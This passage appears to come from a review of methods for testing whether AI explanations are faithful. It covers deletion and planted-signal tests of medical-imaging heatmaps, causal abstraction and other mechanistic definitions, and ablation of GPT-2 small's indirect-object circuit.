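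Lago and colleagues combined randomisation with a form of deletion to compare two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Eigen CAM makes its heatmap from the dominant patterns in the network's activations. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network in turn and records the effect on the output. The researchers had trained the network to detect lesions 7 mm in radius in simulated fatty breasts. It separated healthy images from those with 7 mm lesions perfectly, so they tested it on 5 mm lesions to make it less accurate.

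Lago and colleagues compared Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM by randomising layers of the network and, in a separate experiment, covering the region that each heatmap scored highest. Ablation CAM came out as the more faithful method. Its heatmaps changed more consistently when layers were randomised, and covering its top region reduced the network's accuracy, while covering Eigen CAM's top region largely did not. Lago and colleagues warn against using accuracy alone, because randomising the layers ruins accuracy whichever explanation method is used, so both methods would seem faithful.

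One of their examples of high fidelity is hard to accept. It is a mammogram whose heatmap changed a great deal after they removed the highlighted region, even though the network's prediction stayed the same. The change in the heatmap does not show that the original heatmap was right. In a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would count against it, because the network evidently did not need that region to make the prediction.

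### Signals known in advance

Deletion and randomisation are indirect tests because researchers do not know the correct heatmap. They can instead apply the method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree's rules. Lago and colleagues call this a white-box check. If the tree diagnoses pneumonia from fever and a blood test and never uses the patient's age, a method that gives age a high score is wrong. But a method that works on a small tree may still fail on a deep network, and some methods cannot be tested this way. Grad-CAM, for instance, needs the internal activations of a neural network, which a decision tree does not have.

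Another option is to keep the deep network and control the signal it learns. In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) stamped a small patch on a tenth of the training chest X-rays and changed the labels of those images to a chosen diagnosis. The retrained network gave that diagnosis for more than 95% of stamped test images but was still about 93% accurate on clean ones. The patch was therefore responsible for the false diagnoses, and a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

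Sun and colleagues scored seven methods by overlap, which is the area the patch and the highlighted region share divided by the area they cover together. Guided backpropagation scored 0.86 for a small circle in the corner but 0.21 for a square three times as wide in the same place. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of an image, scored 0.77 for the circle in the corner and 0.0007 for the same circle at random positions.

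A faithful heatmap can have a low overlap with a large planted patch, because the network may need only part of the patch to recognise it and the heatmap would highlight only that part. Researchers who plant a signal know where it is, but they may not know how much of it the network uses.

Jin and colleagues partly checked this in an experiment with synthetic brain tumours. The tumour's shape matched the diagnosis every time on one type of MRI scan, T1C, and 70% of the time on another, FLAIR. They then tested the trained network on images where the two scans disagreed. It was 99% accurate when T1C showed the right shape and 0% accurate when FLAIR did, so it had learned to use T1C alone.

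They then measured how much of each heatmap's score on T1C fell inside the tumour. Guided backpropagation had the highest average, 0.49. The measure ignored the other scans, so it did not penalise methods that outlined the tumour on those too. Smooth Grad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, had done well in both glioma tests on real patients but scored 0.03 here. The methods' ranking on synthetic tumours had almost no correlation with either ranking on real ones. The synthetic task used a different network, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer cannot use synthetic scans to choose a method for real scans.

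Known signals can also be used to test the deletion and insertion tests themselves. A spectrum is a graph of how a sample absorbs or scatters light, with peaks that depend on the sample's chemistry. In *Causal Responsibility Based Explainable AI for Vibrational Spectroscopy*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) simulated spectra of biological mixtures and added one, two or three artificial peaks to define three classes. A network learned to recognise the classes with 99.9% accuracy.

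Blake and colleagues compared their own method, Spec-ReX, with Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP. Spec-ReX hides parts of a spectrum and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. They tried several ways of filling the hidden parts, including a smooth quadratic curve and the spectrum's minimum value.

| Method | Share of attribution on the true peaks | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
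|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-ReX, quadratic fill | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| SHAP, dataset average | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Spec-ReX, minimum fill | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The method with the best insertion score placed only 9% of its attribution on the true peaks. Insertion also ranked Grad-CAM above SHAP, although SHAP was clearly more accurate. Grad-CAM placed 1% of its attribution on the true peaks, but this figure understates its accuracy because its coarse maps marked the right neighbourhoods slightly off-centre. Deletion did better because it ranked Grad-CAM last, but it could not distinguish SHAP from the best version of Spec-ReX.

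Blake and colleagues then trained a network to detect DNA in chemical mixtures they had prepared in the laboratory. These were closer to real data, so the correct answer was less certain. Grad-CAM highlighted 34% of the known DNA peaks, Spec-ReX 2% and SHAP none. The deletion test reversed the order, with SHAP best at 0.05, followed by Spec-ReX at 0.19 and Grad-CAM at 0.36. Either result could be misleading. Peaks can shift in a real mixture, and the network could have used differences between the samples other than the known peaks.

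For tissue from patients, there was no correct answer to compare the heatmaps against. Blake and colleagues trained two networks to detect cancerous and precancerous changes in the oesophagus, and their heatmaps highlighted different parts of the spectrum. The researchers conclude that networks trained for the same task can learn different strategies. If so, there is no single correct heatmap for the disease, and each network needs its own test.

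### Images unlike any scan

When a researcher covers part of a scan with a black square, the network receives an image unlike anything in its training data. Its output may change because evidence is missing or because the square is strange, and the deletion test does not separate these two causes.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into healthy, benign and malignant, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three of them replaced the patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the image alone but prevents the network from using the patch in its calculations. These are the deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods:

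| Order of removal | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The best method beat the random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so covering almost any part of the image disrupted the network's predictions, and it hardly mattered which part was covered first. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that all the heatmaps were worthless.

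Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changed with the type of replacement. The evidence is weaker at the top of the ranking, because the same two methods led every time and their confidence intervals overlapped. The study's network was also only 57% accurate, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

Attention masking avoids strange images, but it works only for transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. Many medical classifiers, including all of Jin and colleagues' networks, are convolutional.

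For other networks, researchers can fill the gap with something more realistic. Blake and colleagues' quadratic curve is a simple example, and they suggest that generative models could produce better replacements but would take more computing time. A generative model might also add new evidence, for instance by drawing a normal blood vessel where the original was abnormal. A precaution that takes less computing time is to repeat the test with several replacements. Blake and colleagues tried four in their simulated experiment and found that the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same.

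Poolpol and colleagues found another source of unfair comparisons. Some methods explain one diagnosis, such as "malignant", while others show what the network used overall. The deletion test measures the probability of one diagnosis, so it favours the first group. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three diagnoses, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random deletion order.

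### Redundant evidence

Suppose that two of the four patches in a scan each contain a cloudy area sufficient for the network to diagnose pneumonia. Removing either lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. (These figures are also invented.)

Removing patches cumulatively shows that the cloudy ones matter. A heatmap that ranks the two cloudy patches first gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the area under the curve is 0.395. One that ranks one cloudy patch first and the other last gives 0.90, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.10, with an area of 0.785. But if the evidence is spread over most of the image, the network can keep its answer until very little is left, and even a good heatmap will score barely better than chance. This may have contributed to the poor results on knees, where the networks had three views of the same joint.

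Spec-ReX handles redundancy in the explanation method itself. It gives each part of a spectrum a score of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other parts that the network needs alongside it to give the same answer. A part that is sufficient by itself has *k* = 0 and scores 1, even if another part would also be sufficient. If the network needs four parts together, each scores 1/4. Finding these scores requires a search through many combinations of parts, which stops when it reaches its computing limit.

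Retraining is a more drastic way to deal with strange images. In the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), researchers remove the highest-scoring features from all the data and train a new network on what is left. Because the new network has been trained on data with gaps, a drop in its accuracy should mean that the missing features mattered. However, training a network for every method and every amount of removal takes a lot of computation, and the result describes the new networks, not the one the heatmaps were meant to explain. The new network can also learn to predict the diagnosis from the pattern of gaps if the explanation method places them differently for different diagnoses.

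Redundancy makes the problem worse, because the new network can learn to use whatever evidence remains. Blake and colleagues tried remove-and-retrain on spectra of oral tissue, using a simple linear model. Accuracy rose on average by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points and did not fall for any method. Removing features at random gave the same result.

F-Fidelity is a compromise that trains the existing network further on inputs with random gaps. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch and keeps the network closer to the original, although it is still a different network. Because the gaps are random, their positions don't reveal the correct output. On Blake and colleagues' simulated spectra, the best version of Spec-ReX placed far more of its attribution on the true peaks than SHAP did. Yet removing the features that SHAP ranked highest reduced performance by 0.17, against 0.02 for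 Spec-ReX, so a developer who used only this test would have picked the less accurate method. Removing the features that SHAP ranked lowest reduced performance by almost as much, 0.16, against 0.00 for Spec-ReX.

### Recommended and actual practice

Few medical studies run any of these tests. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 124 studies of explainable AI in medical imaging from 2019 to 2024 and found that only 10 had formally evaluated their explanations with defined metrics. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies and found eight with some quantitative evaluation, but none of the eight met its definition of formal faithfulness testing.

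Fayaz and colleagues recommend covering the highlighted regions, measuring how much the prediction drops, and reporting the areas under insertion and deletion curves. For CT scans and X-rays that need a rapid diagnosis, they suggest deletion curves with 5 to 10 steps to limit computing time. They also found that guided backpropagation was one of the two methods most vulnerable to noise, with heatmaps that changed by more than 40% after minor alterations to the image.

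Following these recommendations would be better than inspecting a few heatmaps by eye. However, a deletion area is hard to interpret without the area for a random order for comparison, and a developer still has to choose what replaces the removed regions. In Poolpol and colleagues' study, that choice largely determined whether the heatmaps looked any better than chance.

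## The mechanistic definitions of faithfulness

Mechanistic researchers want an explanation to describe the computation that a heatmap leaves out, and to predict what will happen when someone alters it.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) illustrates the difference with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them online. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap that highlighted the label would be right, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. If the same neuron responds to a picture of a phone and to the word "phone", a label can substitute for the object, and CLIP is likely to make the same mistake with other objects and words.

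Researchers can also predict a network's behaviour by experimenting on its inputs. DeGrave and colleagues showed how swapping laterality markers affected a COVID-19 detector without examining any activations. But they had to suspect the markers first, and the result applied only to markers. Kästner and Crook argue that nobody can test every input a deployed system might receive, and that knowing how the parts of a network work together helps to predict its behaviour on untested inputs.

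Their main example of such knowledge comes from Chris Olah's group, which studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. The group traced the curve-detecting neurons back through the early layers and about 50,000 weights. Neurons near the input detect edge-like patterns, which later neurons combine into lines and rough curves, and then into curves. To test whether the final neurons were responding to particular curved objects instead of curves in general, the group showed them artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did.

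Kästner and Crook call this last experiment a severe test, meaning one that a false account would very probably have failed. The experiment shows that the steps the group described are enough to detect curves, but it is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses those steps, because different procedures can give the same results.

### Same answers, different steps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define behavioural interpretability as the black-box study of a model's inputs and outputs on a finite set of test cases. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model on those inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a tolerance, calling a simplified description of a circuit η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of a task.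 The usual scores for circuits also measure behavioural faithfulness.

This definition leaves out which procedure computes a function. For example, one procedure computes "A or B, but not both" as (A or B) and not (A and B), while another computes it as (A and not B) or (B and not A). In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output of both procedures |
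|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same output on all four possible inputs, so both are behaviourally faithful to any network that computes this function correctly. Testing inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose the network has two intermediate units whose activations are the columns "A or B" and "A and B". The first procedure matches all eight intermediate values. The second, with its two steps in the order shown, matches only four. At most one of the procedures can describe what these units compute. Neither might describe another network, which could, for example, add A and B as numbers and check whether the total is exactly 1.

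Ayonrinde and Jaburi build their definition of explanatory faithfulness on this comparison. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model *M*, over a set of data *D*, to the extent that

*s*<sub>i</sub> ≈ *x*<sub>i</sub> at each layer *i*, for inputs in *D*,

where *s*<sub>i</sub> stands for the intermediate values that the explanation gives and *x*<sub>i</sub> for the network's activations. They call the ideal target of this matching the "ur-explanation", an account of the network's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it learned. The definition does not specify how close the match has to be, or how to measure the distance between an explanation in words and a list of activations.

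### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction tests an explanation by intervening on the network rather than by comparing activations. A researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records a chosen activation. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, called the base, but replaces that activation with the recorded value and reads the new output. The explanation is a small program, so the researcher can make the corresponding swap in it. If the explanation is right, the program's output matches the network's.

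Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, write IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) for the output of model *M* on base *b* when variable *V* has the value it would take on source *s*. An explanation *H* is a causal abstraction of a network *L* if, for every pair of inputs *b* and *s*,

IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*) = κ(IntInv(*L*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))).

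Here Π(*V*) is the part of the network that supposedly holds the variable *V*. The function κ turns the network's numerical output into an answer, for instance by picking the most probable category. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which the equation holds.

The experiment distinguishes the two procedures for "A or B, but not both". In the network whose units compute "A or B" and "A and B", the researcher copies the first unit's value from a source input where only B is true to a base input where both A and B are false. The first unit then holds 1, the second still holds 0, and the network outputs "true". Under the second procedure, the first unit would hold "A and not B", which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap should change nothing and the output should stay "false".

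Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and so 32 swaps across the two units. The first procedure predicts all 32 results correctly. The second gets 20 right (62.5%), although it describes neither unit correctly. Predicting "true" every time would score 56.25%, so an interchange accuracy needs a baseline, just as a deletion area does.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with a subtler fault. Their network answers "A and B" correctly on all four inputs, and the proposed explanation is that one unit stands for A and the other for B. The first unit actually computes 0.45A + 0.05B, the second computes 0.05A + 0.50B, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05. But if a researcher takes the first unit's value from an input where only A is true (0.45) and the second's from one where only B is true (0.50), the sum is 0.95 and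 the network answers "false", although under the explanation it should answer "true". Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way, so accuracy is 81.25%. After Geiger and colleagues adjusted the weights with a single training step based on one such swap, accuracy rose to 100%, and the network still answered all four ordinary inputs correctly.

The sum of 0.95 never occurs when the network runs normally. Like the black squares of the deletion test, a swap can put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, so we may learn little about ordinary use from a failed swap. The swap did show, however, that each unit carries a little of the other input and that the network needs this extra amount to reach its threshold. Someone would need to know this to edit the network, though not to predict its answers.

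According to Geiger and colleagues, complex networks rarely score 100%, and the higher the score, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the explanation instead of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

*Causal Abstraction* treats behavioural faithfulness as the special case in which the explanation has an input and an output but no intermediate values to swap, so researchers can compare only the outputs. The theory also covers ablation and several other mechanistic methods. The paper compares explaining a network to studying the weather or an economy, where scientists group many small variables into a few large ones, but holds that researchers can test claims about a network more strictly by experiment.

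Researchers still have to choose Π, the match between the explanation's variables and parts of the network. A variable may correspond to a pattern spread over many neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) develops a way to search for such patterns. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if researchers may use any match, however complicated, so the search needs limits. In the two-unit network above, even an unlimited search of the units would not find a match for the second procedure. The units hold the same values when only A is true as when only B is true, so no formula can recover "A and not B" from them. A larger network may keep far more information about its input than it uses, which leaves more room for a false match.

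### Rebuilding each component

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) criticise both definitions in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Matching an explanation to a network layer by layer assumes that layers are the natural steps of the computation. But a network can spread one step over several layers, and designers can often flatten several layers into one, so the number of layers is partly an engineering choice. Causal abstraction avoids this problem, but researchers must already have a candidate explanation to test.

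Their account starts from a diagram of the network's components and the connections between them. For a component *f*, they write *f* for the function it computes. Researchers can explain a component from its place in the diagram, which gives an explanation *I*<sub>S</sub>(*f*), or from what it does, which gives *I*<sub>C</sub>(*f*). A valid interpretation requires the two to agree:

*I*<sub>S</sub>(*f*) = *I*<sub>C</sub>(*f*).

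If a researcher labels a unit "edge detector" because it sits in an early layer, but it responds only to colour, the condition fails.

Agreement is not enough, since "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every component. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require an explanation to contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the component from it. If *I*\*<sub>C</sub> is the rebuilding step and *d* measures the difference between two functions, an interpretation is compositionally faithful when

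*d*(*f*, *I*\*<sub>C</sub>(*I*<sub>S</sub>(*f*))) ≤ ε for every component *f*.

For the unit that computes "A or B", the description "a logical operation" fails because it fits "A and B" equally well, whereas "true if at least one input is true" succeeds. Researchers can choose *d* to suit their purpose. Measuring the difference only on natural inputs shows whether the explanation fits ordinary behaviour. Measuring it on altered activations also tests whether the explanation is causally correct.

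Gauderis and colleagues say that this definition subsumes both behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, because anyone who can rebuild all the components can assemble them into a network that behaves like the original. This is true if the rebuilt components are exact, but if they are only accurate to within a tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass through the network. If an early component is off by 0.01 and each of the next two components multiplies its input by 10, the final output is off by 1.

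They also recommend rewriting a network into simpler components before explaining it. In the strict version of their theory, the rewriting preserves the function of every original component. In practice, they only limit how far the outputs of the two whole networks may differ. Rewriting the first procedure for "A or B, but not both" as the second would meet this looser condition, since the outputs are identical. An explanation could then be faithful to every component of the rewritten network and still describe steps that the original never takes.

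### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a mechanistic explanation as one that meets four conditions.

A mechanistic explanation has to be model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network and not the software around it. A chatbot, for example, runs a language model repeatedly, each time choosing a piece of text from the probabilities the model returns. The reasoning that some chatbots write before answering belongs to this larger system, so reading it does not count as mechanistic interpretability.

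An explanation must also be ontic, meaning that the things it refers to exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation has causes and effects in the right order, but it fails because there is no aether. In a neural network, the entities whose existence is in doubt are features, the concepts that researchers say its activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether activations represent something, such as fur in a photograph. First, the activations must carry information about whether the photograph shows fur. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, copying that information into the activations for a photograph without fur must make the network more likely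 to mistake the subject for something furry.

The third condition is that the explanation be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of causes from input to output. An explanation that a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move farther apart qualifies, because it describes the mechanism. Citing the law that all metals expand when heated does not qualify, nor does citing a correlation, even a reliable one such as high ice cream sales on days with shark attacks.

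Finally, the explanation has to be falsifiable, so that researchers can derive predictions from it and find out whether they are wrong.

A heatmap meets some of these conditions, since it concerns the model and a deletion test can refute it. But it doesn't describe the steps between the pixels and the output, so it is not causal-mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that explanations outside their definition can still be valuable, and that the four conditions define only one kind of research.

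### Whether the network contains an explanation

Explanatory faithfulness presupposes something inside the network that an explanation can match. A network might instead have memorised its training examples or rely on hundreds of unrelated rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this happens in some cases.

An explanation always exists in one sense, because a researcher can write down every arithmetic operation that the network performs on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this list amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* similarly notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. The dispute is over whether a much shorter explanation also exists.

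Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers of science use to defend the view that successful theories are approximately true, since it would otherwise be a miracle that they predict new observations so well. Networks also make accurate predictions on data they weren't trained on, so by the same reasoning their internal structures probably correspond to real regularities in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher says they do, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong.

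The first step supports less than it seems to. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did better on new X-rays from familiar hospitals by exploiting those hospitals' different pneumonia rates. The regularity they had learned was real, but it concerned the hospitals rather than lungs. Good performance also does not show that a network uses one compact procedure rather than a large collection of small ones. The argument is most convincing for networks that keep working when conditions change.

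The second step depends on how demanding the tests are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* holds that interpretations are not unique, because describing the same circuit at a different level of detail gives a different interpretation. The two positions are compatible if there is one computation with many correct summaries, but then the claim that an explanation matches the network is incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

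### Whether anyone can understand it

The full list of a network's operations is useless to a reader, but none of the definitions of faithfulness above penalises it for that. A short explanation could also be useless if it relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which no human could grasp.

They respond with a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weaker form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks, given good explanations and enough time. They do not argue that it is true, but say that the field will face insurmountable obstacles if it is false. They also accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who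 wants to adjust its behaviour roughly.

Researchers still have to choose between explanations that all seem acceptable. For example, two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) respond to this case with a framework of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula. In the table, *E* is the explanation and *P* is probability.

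| Virtue | Measure | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *P*(*x*<sub>T</sub> given *E*) | How probable the explanation makes the data that researchers used to develop it |
| Fruitfulness | *P*(*x*<sub>I</sub> given *E*) | How probable it makes data that they did not have at the time |
| Co-explanation | log[*P*(*x*<sub>T</sub> given *E*) / ∏<sub>i</sub> *P*(*x*<sub>T,i</sub> given *E*)] | How much better it accounts for the observations together than one by one |
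| Conciseness | Length of *E* in bits, given background knowledge | How short it is, where shorter is better |
| Hard to vary | *E* is a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity | Whether every small change makes it less accurate or needlessly complicated |

The framework requires every explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a causal mechanism. Its most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity (which includes conciseness), fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

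The last of these penalises exceptions added to rescue an explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation is 50 bits long and the logarithm of its accuracy is −10, so its score is −10 − 50 = −60. A researcher then adds a 20-bit exception to cover some awkward cases, which improves the logarithm to −4. The score falls to −74 because the exception adds 20 bits but improves the logarithm by only 6. If a 3-bit change had achieved the same improvement, the score would have risen to −57, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

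These virtues cannot replace a comparison with the network's internal values. The first procedure for "A or B, but not both" uses four logical operations and the second uses five. If the only data are inputs and outputs, the two are equally accurate and simplicity favours the first, even if the network uses the second. Once the data include activations, accuracy can show which procedure the network uses. Simplicity is then useful for rejecting the full list of operations as an explanation, and fruitfulness for rejecting an explanation that fits only the examples its developers examined.

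Gauderis and colleagues handle the trade-off by setting a minimum level of faithfulness and looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it. They measure complexity in two parts. One is the length of the network's description in terms of its components, which a computer can minimise. The other is the difficulty of relating those components to human concepts, which varies from person to person. A shorter description can be harder to relate to human concepts, for instance if it replaces several familiar components with one compact but obscure formula.

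Barez and colleagues describe the virtues framework as largely conceptual so far and call for concrete tests and benchmarks. They treat human interpretability as a separate dimension of evaluation because researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful. One of their measures of interpretability is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's outputs on new inputs. If people predict 60% of the outputs correctly without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation scores 0.15. The full list of the model's operations would probably score close to zero.

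## Testing circuits by ablation

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small assigns a much higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that produces this behaviour. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, was tiny beside the leading models of 2022, but nobody had explained in such detail how a language model handles natural sentences, and the circuit became the most studied in the field.

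Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since *e*<sup>3.56</sup> ≈ 35. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to other words, which are not included in the logit difference.

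### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The circuit contains 26 of them, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes. Three classes carry out the main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
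3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this to any of three heads, which they identified as the name movers. To check that these heads copy names, they simulated each one attending to a given name. That name was among the five most probable outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then used the same procedure to find the heads that influence the name movers, and the heads that influence those.

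Two other heads in the circuit lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being badly wrong when it makes a mistake. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

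### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences from the same template with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The average preserves the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. They wrote *F*(*M*) for the average logit difference of the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference after knocking out every head outside the circuit *C*.

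Their first criterion, faithfulness, requires the gap

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. This figure describes 26 heads working with the rest of the network's machinery in place. Wang and colleagues knocked out only attention heads and left the other layers, called MLPs, intact. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

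A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, and either one produces a logit difference of 4 by itself. A researcher who finds only *C*<sub>1</sub> measures no gap between it and the full model. But if the researcher knocks out *C*<sub>1</sub> in both, the full model still produces 4 through *C*<sub>2</sub>, while the proposed circuit produces 0.

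The second criterion, completeness, generalises this check. For every set *K* of parts of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

should be small, where ∖ *K* means "with *K* knocked out". Nobody can test every set, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise calls completeness computationally intractable. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled. Random sets gave low scores, and so did knocking out a whole class of heads. They then built sets step by step, at each step choosing the part that increased the score most. This search found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. (It is a coincidence that the circuit also recovered 87%.) Under those knockouts, the circuit and the model behaved almost as differently as a model that can do the task and one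 that cannot. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

Minimality, the third criterion, excludes parts that do nothing. For each part *v* of the circuit there should be some set *K* for which

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. The set *K* is there because of redundancy. Removing a backup name mover may change little while the main name movers are working, so the researcher has to knock those out first. Every part of the circuit passed, but some only just, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

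Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that left out the backup heads, the heads that lower the correct name's score, and some other heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who considered only faithfulness would have chosen the naive circuit and missed the backup heads. Random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but the step-by-step search gave both circuits similarly bad scores.

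The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, then repeating the right name should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rate the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account did not cover.

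### Six choices in an ablation

The 87% depends on how the researchers carried out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Alternatives | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons | Attention heads |
| What to replace | A part's whole output, one connection, or a path through the network | Whole output |
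| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average |
| Positions in the text | All of them, or only those that the circuit leaves out | Only those left out |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original sentence, or repair a run on an altered one | Damage |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

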